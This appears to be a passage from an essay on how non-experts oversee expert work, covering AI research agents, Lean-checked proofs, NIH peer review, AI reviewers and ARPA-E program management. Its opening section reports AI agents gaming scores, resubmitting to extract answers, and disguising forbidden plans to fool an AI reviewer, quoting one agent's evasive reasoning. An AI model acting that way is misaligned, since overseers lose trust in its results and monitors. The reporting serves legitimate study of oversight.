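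The agents also gamed the measure. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents simply ran the program. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct answer. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but this required people who understood the task well enough to see that a high score did not measure what it was supposed to.

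The design of the August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, mentioned earlier, made gaming harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure at a time in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and leaking private information. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the result was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of those shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero however well it did on the others. A second AI system read the code for each method before allowing it to run.

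The share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flawed measures of success. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the ideas of six experienced researchers. These averages make the agents' lead look larger than it was. In the main deception run, the agents tried and revised more than 150 methods, and the result is the score of the best one. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best method on deception did 20% better than the best human idea. The agents still came out ahead on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, usually within a working day, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

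These gains carried over better than those in April. On another benchmark that the agents had never optimised for, their top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The improvement also persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large (4.5 times for deception). In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

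In a smaller trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version, closed 72%. The agent optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten failures.

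The August results also illustrate the multitask problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the agents earned nothing for preserving these abilities beyond the minimum, and the tests were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the score for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall is statistically clear, but ten in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. A principal who saw only that every method had passed would have missed this decline.

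An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise the score. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. One agent reasoned about such a plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". It could predict how the reviewer would apply the rule, which is part of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for, but it used that prediction to evade the rule. None of the disguised plans reached the top three, but the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

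### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematics allows a much stricter test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a program that does this checking. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows, so the writer's honesty and skill hardly matter. An AI system could cheat only by exploiting a bug in Lean or by proving something other than what people think it has proved. Lean has had at least one serious bug.

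Proofs in ordinary prose give much less assurance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven papers by OpenAI on central problems in mathematics. In each paper, an AI reviewing tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake that OpenAI's own review had missed, although the main conclusions survived correction. In another case, an AI system repaired a faulty proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof again.

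With a formal proof, the human reader can concentrate on the statement of the theorem, though this can still be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any power n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be discovered because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

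An expert can spot the problem with zero in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, states its result in a file that draws on over 250,000 lines of code. Only about 5,600 of those lines, or about 2%, contain the definitions a reader would have to check to know what the theorem means. But when the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the key definitions carefully.

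An outsider can also misread what a formal proof covers. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main claim is a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A funder who had agreed to pay for "a result with a Lean proof" would have had to pay for all 38.

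Checking a result can still require a lot of expert judgement, as it did with OpenAI's October 2026 proof about Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and OpenAI's AI system supplied one. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026), and there was also a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. One member was Arthur Jaffe, whose *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, written with Witten, describes the problem.

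In the committee's report *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. In early November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak. It established that a mathematical object existed, but not quite that the object was Yang–Mills theory, much as a proof that some rectangle exists does not show that a square does. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. A layperson who had run Lean on the original files would have seen the proof accepted and had no reason to ask for a stronger test.

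Lean also cannot determine who deserves credit. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. This matters to anyone offering a prize, because the researchers who did the earlier work may be less willing to publish the next useful step if someone else collects the prize for it.

The committee withheld the material while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. It still thinks a short check before release is valuable, but now says the physics community should decide on such delays openly, and that the group applying the policy should not set it.

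## Grant peer review: borrowing the judgment of other experts

When nobody can write a test in advance, a principal can ask other experts what they think. OpenAI did this with its Yang–Mills proof, and research agencies do it with tens of thousands of grant applications a year. The agencies' task is harder because the work they are paying for does not exist yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has relied on panels of outside scientists since the 1940s. Officials who could not judge the experiments themselves still influence what the NIH funds, mostly through decisions they make before and after the panel meets.

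### One application's route through NIH

A biologist wants five years of funding to study how tumours hide from the immune system. Before the biologist applies, Congress has already divided NIH's budget among its institutes, most of which cover a disease, an organ or a stage of life. A senator who knows no biology can vote to move money from cancer to Alzheimer's disease, and that shift would lower the biologist's chances however good the idea is. Each institute also publishes calls for applications, some of which reserve money for particular topics.

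NIH also writes the criteria. Since January 2025, reviewers of most research grants have judged only whether the applicant's expertise and institution are adequate, instead of giving them a numerical score. NIH made the change partly to reduce the advantage of famous applicants and institutions. By changing the criteria, officials could affect how thousands of applications fared without having to read them.

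The application then goes to a panel, often of about 20 scientists from universities and hospitals. An NIH employee called a scientific review officer recruits the panel and picks at least three members to read the application closely. The officer does not score the science, but choosing three immunologists instead of three cancer geneticists may determine the outcome.

Each of the three reviewers writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1, the best, to 9. They largely trust the applicant's early data and leave fraud to misconduct offices. According to the *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025), they should write mainly for the institute's staff and advisory council, and should stay candid even though the applicant will also see the critique.

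NIH panels normally discuss only the better-scoring half of applications. They are now discussing fewer because NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, not counting those from small businesses. Most panels will discuss 30 to 35% of applications, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Applications in the middle third can still win funding without panel discussion.

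If the tumour project is chosen for discussion, the three reviewers give their opinions, the panel debates them, and every member votes, including those who have only skimmed the application. According to the *Grant stage indicator*, a guide from NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, NIH averages the votes to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.34 becomes a score of 23. Some panels score more generously than others, so for many applications NIH also calculates a percentile, which ranks the score against others from the same panel over roughly the past year. A percentile of 12 puts the project in about the top 12%.

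The institute's advisory council, which includes scientists and representatives of the public, then looks at the result. NIH can fund only applications that both the panel and the council recommend, according to the archived NIH page *Peer Review Process*, but councils seldom reconsider the scientific merits. Program staff draw up a funding plan, and the institute's leaders make the awards.

For years many NIH institutes set a "payline" and funded almost every application with a better percentile. Staff could still fund a project that missed the payline if it filled a gap, or skip one that duplicated work they already funded. In November 2025 NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines and to weigh the reviews alongside their own priorities, which gives staff more room to fund projects out of percentile order.

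Most of this steering sets the topic of the research. An official can get more cancer research without being able to rank cancer projects. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials keep formal authority over every award, while the panel has much of the real authority. But the panel judges only the applications that the officials' budgets and calls have attracted.

### How far reviewers agree

Grant peer review depends on the panel knowing something the officials do not. If a second panel of equally good scientists would choose different projects, the officials are getting less knowledge from the panel than they think.

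Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, tested this with 150 applications to the National Science Foundation, another US agency, in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The agency had funded half of them. A new set of reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin flips would have reversed half. They concluded that whether an application was funded depended about equally on its merits and on which reviewers it happened to get.

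Machine learning researchers have repeated the exercise with finished papers. In 2014 the conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 26% of them. This is a good deal worse than the similar figure from 1981, because each committee accepted only about 22% of papers, and two committees choosing that many at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again.

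In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 cancer applications in a process modeled on NIH's. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for two different ones. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing only good applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that this alone can produce such a result. When they kept only the top-scoring proposals from a set of reviews with measurable agreement, the estimated agreement fell to zero.

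Discussion helps less than it seems to. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier and colleagues compared four mock panels. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. An official who watched only one meeting would have seen the scientists converge and might reasonably have concluded that they were finding the right answer.

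### Whether good scores lead to good research

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with the research that followed. After controlling for the applicant's record and institution, they found that a percentile score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The panels therefore seem to add information that an official could not get from a CV, which funders who prefer to back people by track record usually rely on instead.

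*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because those grants compete for funding when money is tight. Within that group, the scores were little better than chance at separating productive grants from unproductive ones.

Part of the dispute is about the range of scores. Suppose that across all applications, the panel's score has a correlation of 0.4 with the quality of the eventual research. Among the top-scoring 20%, the scores differ much less from one another, while luck and unforeseen difficulties vary as much as before. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the correlation in that group is only 0.2. The score then explains 4% of the variation in quality, down from 16%, even though the reviewers are just as skilled. Similarly,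 height predicts basketball ability much better in the general population than among professionals.

Both studies also lack outcomes for most applications with poor scores, because NIH does not fund them. The few it does fund are unusual because staff picked them out, and if staff picked well, these projects will do better than their scores predicted and make the panel look less accurate than it was.

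Restricted range is a better defense of the reviewers than of the payline, because an institute that can fund one application in eight still has to choose among strong ones using scores that carry little information at that level. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found the same pattern when they followed up the NeurIPS papers. Better scores went with more citations among rejected papers, which mostly appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Both results rely on citation counts, which favor fashionable topics and may miss a discovery that takes 20 years to matter.

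### Reviewers who know the field too well

An official who distrusts a panel may want to fill it with people who have no stake in the field. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a drawback to this. Li examined about 100,000 NIH applications and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent panel members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who were close to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent members.

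Review panels were biased toward applicants whose work was close to that of influential reviewers, scoring them higher than others whose research turned out equally good. But the panels were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in those reviewers' areas, and the benefit of this extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. Barring everybody close to the topic would make the process look fairer but would probably make the choices a little worse.

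In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias. Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own speciality. The study randomly assigned 142 reviewers to 150 proposals at a medical school, which produced 2,130 evaluations. These reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, whereas NIH's do, which may explain the difference. An expert sees more flaws in familiar work, but may forgive them when the applicant is a respected colleague. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also measured closeness differently.

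In the same experiment, the most novel proposals received lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined medical subject terms that earlier papers had not combined. The study did not follow the projects to see which would have worked, so some of the novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores. Still, an agency that wants bold research has reason to worry, and it can respond without judging any proposal itself. NIH, for example, runs separate competitions for high-risk projects, with different criteria.

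### Drawing lots

If panels can weed out poor applications but cannot rank the good ones, a funder could ask them only whether each application meets the standard, then choose by lottery among those that do. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas.

Following an unbiased score picks better projects on average than ignoring it, however noisy the score is. Supporters of lotteries often argue that scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, but by itself this is a weak argument. With 1,000 applications, money for 100, and the same correlation of 0.4 as before, funding the 100 with the best scores gives projects that average 0.70 standard deviations better than the whole pool. Drawing 100 at random from the best-scoring 200 gives 0.56, so the lottery loses 20% of the benefit of review. If the correlation were only 0.1, both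 figures would be a quarter as large, and the lottery would still lose 20%.

The case for lotteries needs at least one further claim. One possibility is that scores carry no information near the top, as Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's results come close to suggesting, so a lottery loses nothing. Another is that scores there are biased, for instance against novelty, so following them does harm. A third is that a lottery saves enough work to be worth some loss of quality. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue for the third in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. When success depends on ranking slightly above one's rivals, scientists spend weeks polishing applications, and that effort produces no research. A lottery removes the reason to polish a proposal beyond the threshold.

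Opponents reply that this is also a reason to send in more applications and weaker ones, since a barely acceptable proposal has the same chance as a brilliant one. An agency that already has too many applications to discuss might then receive even more. A funder could instead improve accuracy by paying for additional reviewers on the close cases. Doubling the number of reviewers reduces the random part of the disagreement, but not any prejudice they share.

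A lottery among closely ranked proposals helps the principal by showing where experts can no longer tell which is better, whereas the gap between the 12th and 14th percentiles looks like a measured difference. It also prevents staff from using close calls to favour projects they like for other reasons.

### When officials stop deferring

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It required each agency to appoint a senior official to review its calls for applications and its discretionary awards and make sure they fit the president's priorities. Agencies could still use peer review, but only as advice, and its recommendations were not to be "routinely deferred to" by these officials. The head of the American Educational Research Association called the order an unprecedented attack on peer review (AERA, *Executive Order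 Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority*, 2025).

Peer review was always advisory in law. The order aimed at the habit of following it, and so at the panels' real authority.

The government then tried to write the policy into binding regulation. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 agencies proposed a rule requiring senior appointees to use their own judgement and not defer to peer review. It would also let agencies end grants "for convenience". The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and opponents threatened to sue. A spending law signed on 2 September bars the budget office from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, up to and including 11 December 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants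 Regulation* (2026) notes that the office may go ahead after that date. The ban does not cancel the 2025 order.

Later in September the White House considered a further order that would have given the budget office discretion over NIH grants, but abandoned it within days after leading senators from both parties objected. *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, asking the administration to send Congress a bill instead. *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reports that the plan could return in another form.

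NIH has meanwhile proposed to withhold the panels' overall scores. Under its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), panels would vote as they do now, but staff, councils and applicants would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or not discussed. The written critiques and the scores for individual criteria would remain. The comment period closed on 13 October.

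The research on reliability gives NIH a decent argument for replacing scores with categories. A score of 18 is not meaningfully better than one of 21, and other US agencies that fund science already do without a reported overall score. But Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, points out that scores also constrain officials. If an institute can fund 10 applications out of 100 and skips the one ranked third to fund the one ranked twentieth, anybody with the scores can ask why. Under the new categories, both would be "most competitive", along with 23 others, and officials would not have to explain the choice. A lottery would avoid false precision without giving officials that freedom.

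Officials can have good reasons to overrule a panel, since scientists may overrate their own specialities or care less than voters do about a neglected disease. But officials can already act on such reasons through budgets and calls for proposals. Reviewing individual awards adds something only if they can tell which projects deserve to be exceptions. An appointee who can't follow the science has to go by features a layperson can recognise, such as the topic, the wording or the university.

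Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative discretion in scientific funding*, studied NIH fellowships for young researchers, some of which institute officials had awarded out of score order. The review panels' recommendations predicted later success in research better than the officials' choices did. These officials worked inside scientific institutes, and political appointees have less expertise to draw on. However, fellowships support individual researchers, and the result may not hold for project grants.

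Nobody can yet measure how the 2025 order has changed the quality of research, because the projects it affected have had little more than a year to produce results. It will also be hard to separate the effect of ignoring reviewers from the effect of cuts in staff and grants over the same period. Newhouse (2026), in *A year after sounding the alarm*, reports that NIH employees who protested in 2025 now consider political influence entrenched.

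### Whether an AI system can be the peer

Reviewers' time is scarce, and an AI system can write a critique in minutes. NIH barred its reviewers in 2023 from putting applications into generative AI tools, because doing so could breach confidentiality. An agency could avoid that problem by running a model on its own computers, but it would still need to know whether the model's critiques were good enough to use.

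*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it. The researchers took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and reduced each to a proposal by removing the results. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers high on soundness and 458 low. Twelve models judged the proposals and, on average, approved 74% of those from the low-rated papers.

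Telling the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong reduced the share of unsound proposals they judged sound to 20%. But they then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals, down from 92%. A funder following their judgments on 100 sound and 100 unsound proposals would have approved 166 with the first prompt, 45% of them unsound, and 56 with the second, 36% of them unsound. Half of the original proposals were unsound, so approval was only weak evidence of soundness with either prompt.

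Models also reacted differently to the stricter wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and accepting 66% of the sound ones. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the reviews through its wording, as NIH can through its review criteria, but with much less idea of what the effect will be.

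The conference's reviewers had read complete papers and may have marked some down for disappointing results that the models were not given. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models got. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The main test was also easier than real reviewing in one respect, because it left out papers with middling scores and papers on which the reviewers disagreed. Newer models have since replaced all twelve and may do better.

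Choosing between two respectable proposals is harder than spotting a broken one. The TASTE benchmark tests the harder task. Its best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced safety researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the best result was only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models of the time at general tasks, scored near 50%.

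Being good at general tasks evidently does not guarantee this kind of judgement. However, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the scores are not a reliable way to rank the models.

Critics of TASTE doubt that its comparison between models and people is fair. The researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, but the models had no such discussion. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers barely agreed with each other. Neither evaluation was very thorough, since each label came from two people who spent less than an hour on it and the models did not search the literature. Some critics suspect that models would do much better if they could discuss the proposals with one another first.

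The human figure is uncertain. Baig and colleagues got 77% by taking each proposal's score from a researcher outside the original discussion, often a different researcher for each proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Using outsiders was a sensible precaution, because discussion in the mock NIH panels increased agreement only among members of the same panel.

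Noisy labels probably do not explain the models' low scores. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers judge independently and are equally accurate. If they agree on 77% of pairs, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match their choices on about 87% of pairs, and a model that matches 60% would be right on about 64%. However, if the researchers share the same mistaken tastes, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model with better judgement would be marked down for disagreeing with them.

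The models did better when the two proposals addressed different research questions, and Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 such pairs. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A funder could perhaps use a model more readily to compare projects across topics than to rank ten proposals for the same call, but the sample is too small to rely on.

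Comparing a model's judgements with what happened later is one way to avoid the noise in human opinion. *TastyBench* does this with citations. It found that the models available at the time did not have superhuman taste, but left open whether they were worse than people. Citations have the faults already mentioned, and a model's training data may have included the results, so a correct answer may reflect recall rather than judgement.

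An agency could start by giving AI reviewers work that people can check. If a model points to a missing control group, the comment saves the panel time when it is right and takes a minute to dismiss when it is wrong. Letting the model rank applications is riskier, because applicants can run the same model themselves and revise until they get a high ranking. Applicants also learn to appeal to human reviewers' preferences, but they cannot repeatedly test drafts on the actual panel. Twenty copies of one model are also likely to miss the same flaw, while the scientists on a panel have different blind spots.

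## Technical staff who work for the buyer

A peer review panel disbands after scoring an application, so its members have no duty to notice if the experiment later stops working. Some agencies therefore employ specialists who choose projects and supervise them until they end. The best known of these agencies is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded early work behind the internet. ARPA-E, an energy research agency modeled on DARPA, received its first money from Congress in 2009.

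Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney describe this "ARPA model" in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). Its main features are flexible administrative rules and program directors with the power to design programs, select projects and manage them. They think it suits research with a practical mission in young technologies that still have much room to improve.

### What a program director does

An ARPA-E program director serves a renewable three-year term and begins by setting a technical goal. In 2010, battery systems for electric cars cost about $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. A program called BEEST had $35 million to find designs that would cost $250 or less and store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A politician could want that result without understanding batteries, but setting the target required someone who knew enough about them to judge that $250 was ambitious but not absurd.

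Outside reviewers score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund and may depart from the scores. The head of the agency formally decides, but nearly always follows the recommendation, according to staff interviewed for *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024). The BEEST program funded 9 of 74 proposals, including some with low scores.

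The director and each winning team next agree on milestones. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the team reports its data every quarter and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. If the team has missed a target, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move its deadline or drop the target. If the team has hit the target easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Directors can also recommend stopping a project, and 25 projects in the Academies' data ended early. A red rating does not automatically end a project, and about a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter. Early-career fellows do some of ARPA-E's laboratory visits, which let the agency see whether the equipment described in a report is running.

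These milestones differ from the conditions of a prize because both sides can read the data. The director can excuse a failure if the team learned something from it, and can also question a success that came too easily.

### Knowing enough to ask

All 32 program directors in the Academies' study had research doctorates in science or engineering. But a director may run about 20 projects and cannot be a leading expert on all of them. The BEEST program alone covered new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Someone who had spent ten years on one of these would be well educated but not an expert in the others.

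Partial knowledge can still be very useful. Suppose a battery team reports 300 watt-hours per kilogram, far above the target. The director asks whether this is the figure for a bare cell or for the whole pack, with its casing and cooling. If cells make up 60% of the pack's weight, the pack stores only 180 watt-hours per kilogram and the team has missed the target. The director can ask this without knowing how to make a cell, but has to know that the two figures differ and that a vague answer is a reason to ask again. A director who runs several projects at once can also compare them. If one team says that damp air ruins a material and another has kept the same material working for a year, the director can find out what the second team does differently.

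George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a program. They include what the researcher is trying to do (stated without jargon), how people do it today, and what the midterm and final "exams" will be. A layperson could ask a contractor these questions but would have trouble telling a good answer from a fluent one.

Program directors also use what they know to judge the reviewers. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that they sometimes gave less weight to a reviewer whose speciality was far from the proposal's subject or who was habitually harsh.

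### Whether the directors choose well

Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished, 55% had average reviewer scores too low to win under a strict ranking. If the scores had made no difference, that share would have been close to 69%, so directors followed the reviewers only loosely. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had just funded the top scorers.

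Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to pick the ones that reviewers disagreed about. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, and one hostile reviewer did it little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than their scores would predict, though only about 2% of reviews used the word.

The low-scoring projects then performed about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 comparisons of publications, patent applications and commercial progress, and 13 showed no significant difference. In the other two, projects with at least one very poor review were less likely to apply for a patent and less likely to produce any measured output. The sample is small enough to hide real differences. For example, the data are consistent with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to publish.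 The outcomes cover six years at most, which is too short to judge an agency that hopes for a few enormous successes. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

Even if the performance was equal, there are two possible explanations. The directors may have seen merits that the reviewers missed, which made up for the low scores. Or the scores may have carried little information, in which case drawing lots would have worked as well as having the directors choose these projects. Results from the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected could help settle this, but nobody has them. Discretion does not guarantee good choices, since the NIH officials mentioned earlier, who awarded fellowships out of score order, did worse than the reviewers.

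The evidence on supervision is slightly more encouraging. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff often modified projects and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced less than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This is consistent with staff being good at spotting trouble, although the cuts themselves may explain some of the difference.

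### Outside advisers

Program directors leave after a few years, and about 70% of the ARPA-E projects in the Academies' study changed director at least once. The Academies found no sign that this hurt the projects. One reason may be that ARPA-E also pays support contractors, including the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, to provide technical knowledge and smooth the handover.

The US Air Force has relied on outside advisers on a much larger scale. In the 1950s it hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering for its first long-range missiles, which meant making sure that their parts worked together. The company could see every missile contractor's designs, and the other contractors objected after it merged with a manufacturer that wanted to sell hardware. In 1960 the Air Force set up the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation to do the job instead. Its engineers redo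 contractors' calculations and retain knowledge of past failures that a newly posted officer could not have.

Advisers like these need to see trade secrets, so they work under unusual rules. Aerospace may not manufacture satellites or compete with the firms it reviews, and it must be open with the government about its affairs. Similarly, long-standing US procurement rules generally bar a commercial firm that gives technical direction on a system from also supplying it, because the firm could steer the design towards its own products.

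These rules stop an adviser from profiting by recommending its own hardware, but the adviser can still gain by recommending more advisory work. It may also hesitate to criticise the office that pays it. A buyer with no technical staff would have trouble noticing either problem.

### Charts for visitors

Good management tools might seem to be a substitute for expertise, and the Navy's Polaris program, which built the first American ballistic missiles launched from submarines, was famous for them. The best known was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, introduced in 1958. For every step in the work, contractors gave an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time was

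(a + 4m + b)/6

so a step with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks counted as 7. A computer added up the steps along each chain of dependent tasks, and the longest chain gave the expected finishing date.

Polaris went to sea in 1960, years ahead of the original plan, and other agencies rushed to copy PERT. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, concluded that PERT had contributed little to the engineering. Many of the technical staff and contractors disliked it or worked around it. But the computers and coloured charts persuaded Congress and the rest of the Navy that the program was under control, so they left it alone. That helped the program's managers, though Congress and the rest of the Navy learned less than they thought.

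On Sapolsky's account, the Navy had control because its capable technical staff dealt directly with the contractors and could make them compete. The staff backed rival designs for the submarines' navigation system. It also accepted a range of about 1,200 nautical miles for the first missile, instead of the planned 1,500, to have one working two years sooner. PERT could show that a step was late, but deciding to give up range for time took engineering and military judgement. PERT's estimates also came from the contractors, so anyone who couldn't recognise a padded estimate couldn't have detected one in the total.

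### When the Air Force gave up oversight

Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and in the 1990s the Air Force tried to save money by giving satellite contractors more responsibility. Under a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility, contractors took over much of the work of defining requirements and making trade-offs. Officials were to have "insight" into the work instead of "oversight" of it.

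One result was SBIRS High, a set of satellites for detecting missile launches. The government estimated the most probable cost at $2.4 billion, and the contractor bid $1.6 billion. The contract began at $2.1 billion, and by March 2002 the program office expected to spend $6.2 billion, according to the Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003). A government auditor quoted by SpaceNews told Congress that the first satellite launched nearly nine years late.

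The 2003 panel concluded that the government had seriously damaged its own ability to manage space programs. Between 1992 and 2003, authorised officer posts in engineering and management at the Air Force's space buying centre fell from 1,428 to 856, while the number of lieutenants, the most junior officers, rose from 76 to 315. Program managers typically stayed for about two years. Some staff who saw problems kept quiet because they believed nobody senior wanted to know, as also happened before NASA's accidents.

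GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), from the office that audits the government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion after interviews with more than 40 people. Program managers often could not tell what lay behind a contractor's proposal, and some were too inexperienced to stand up to a contractor who was mismanaging the work. Managers turned to outside experts, but there were too few.

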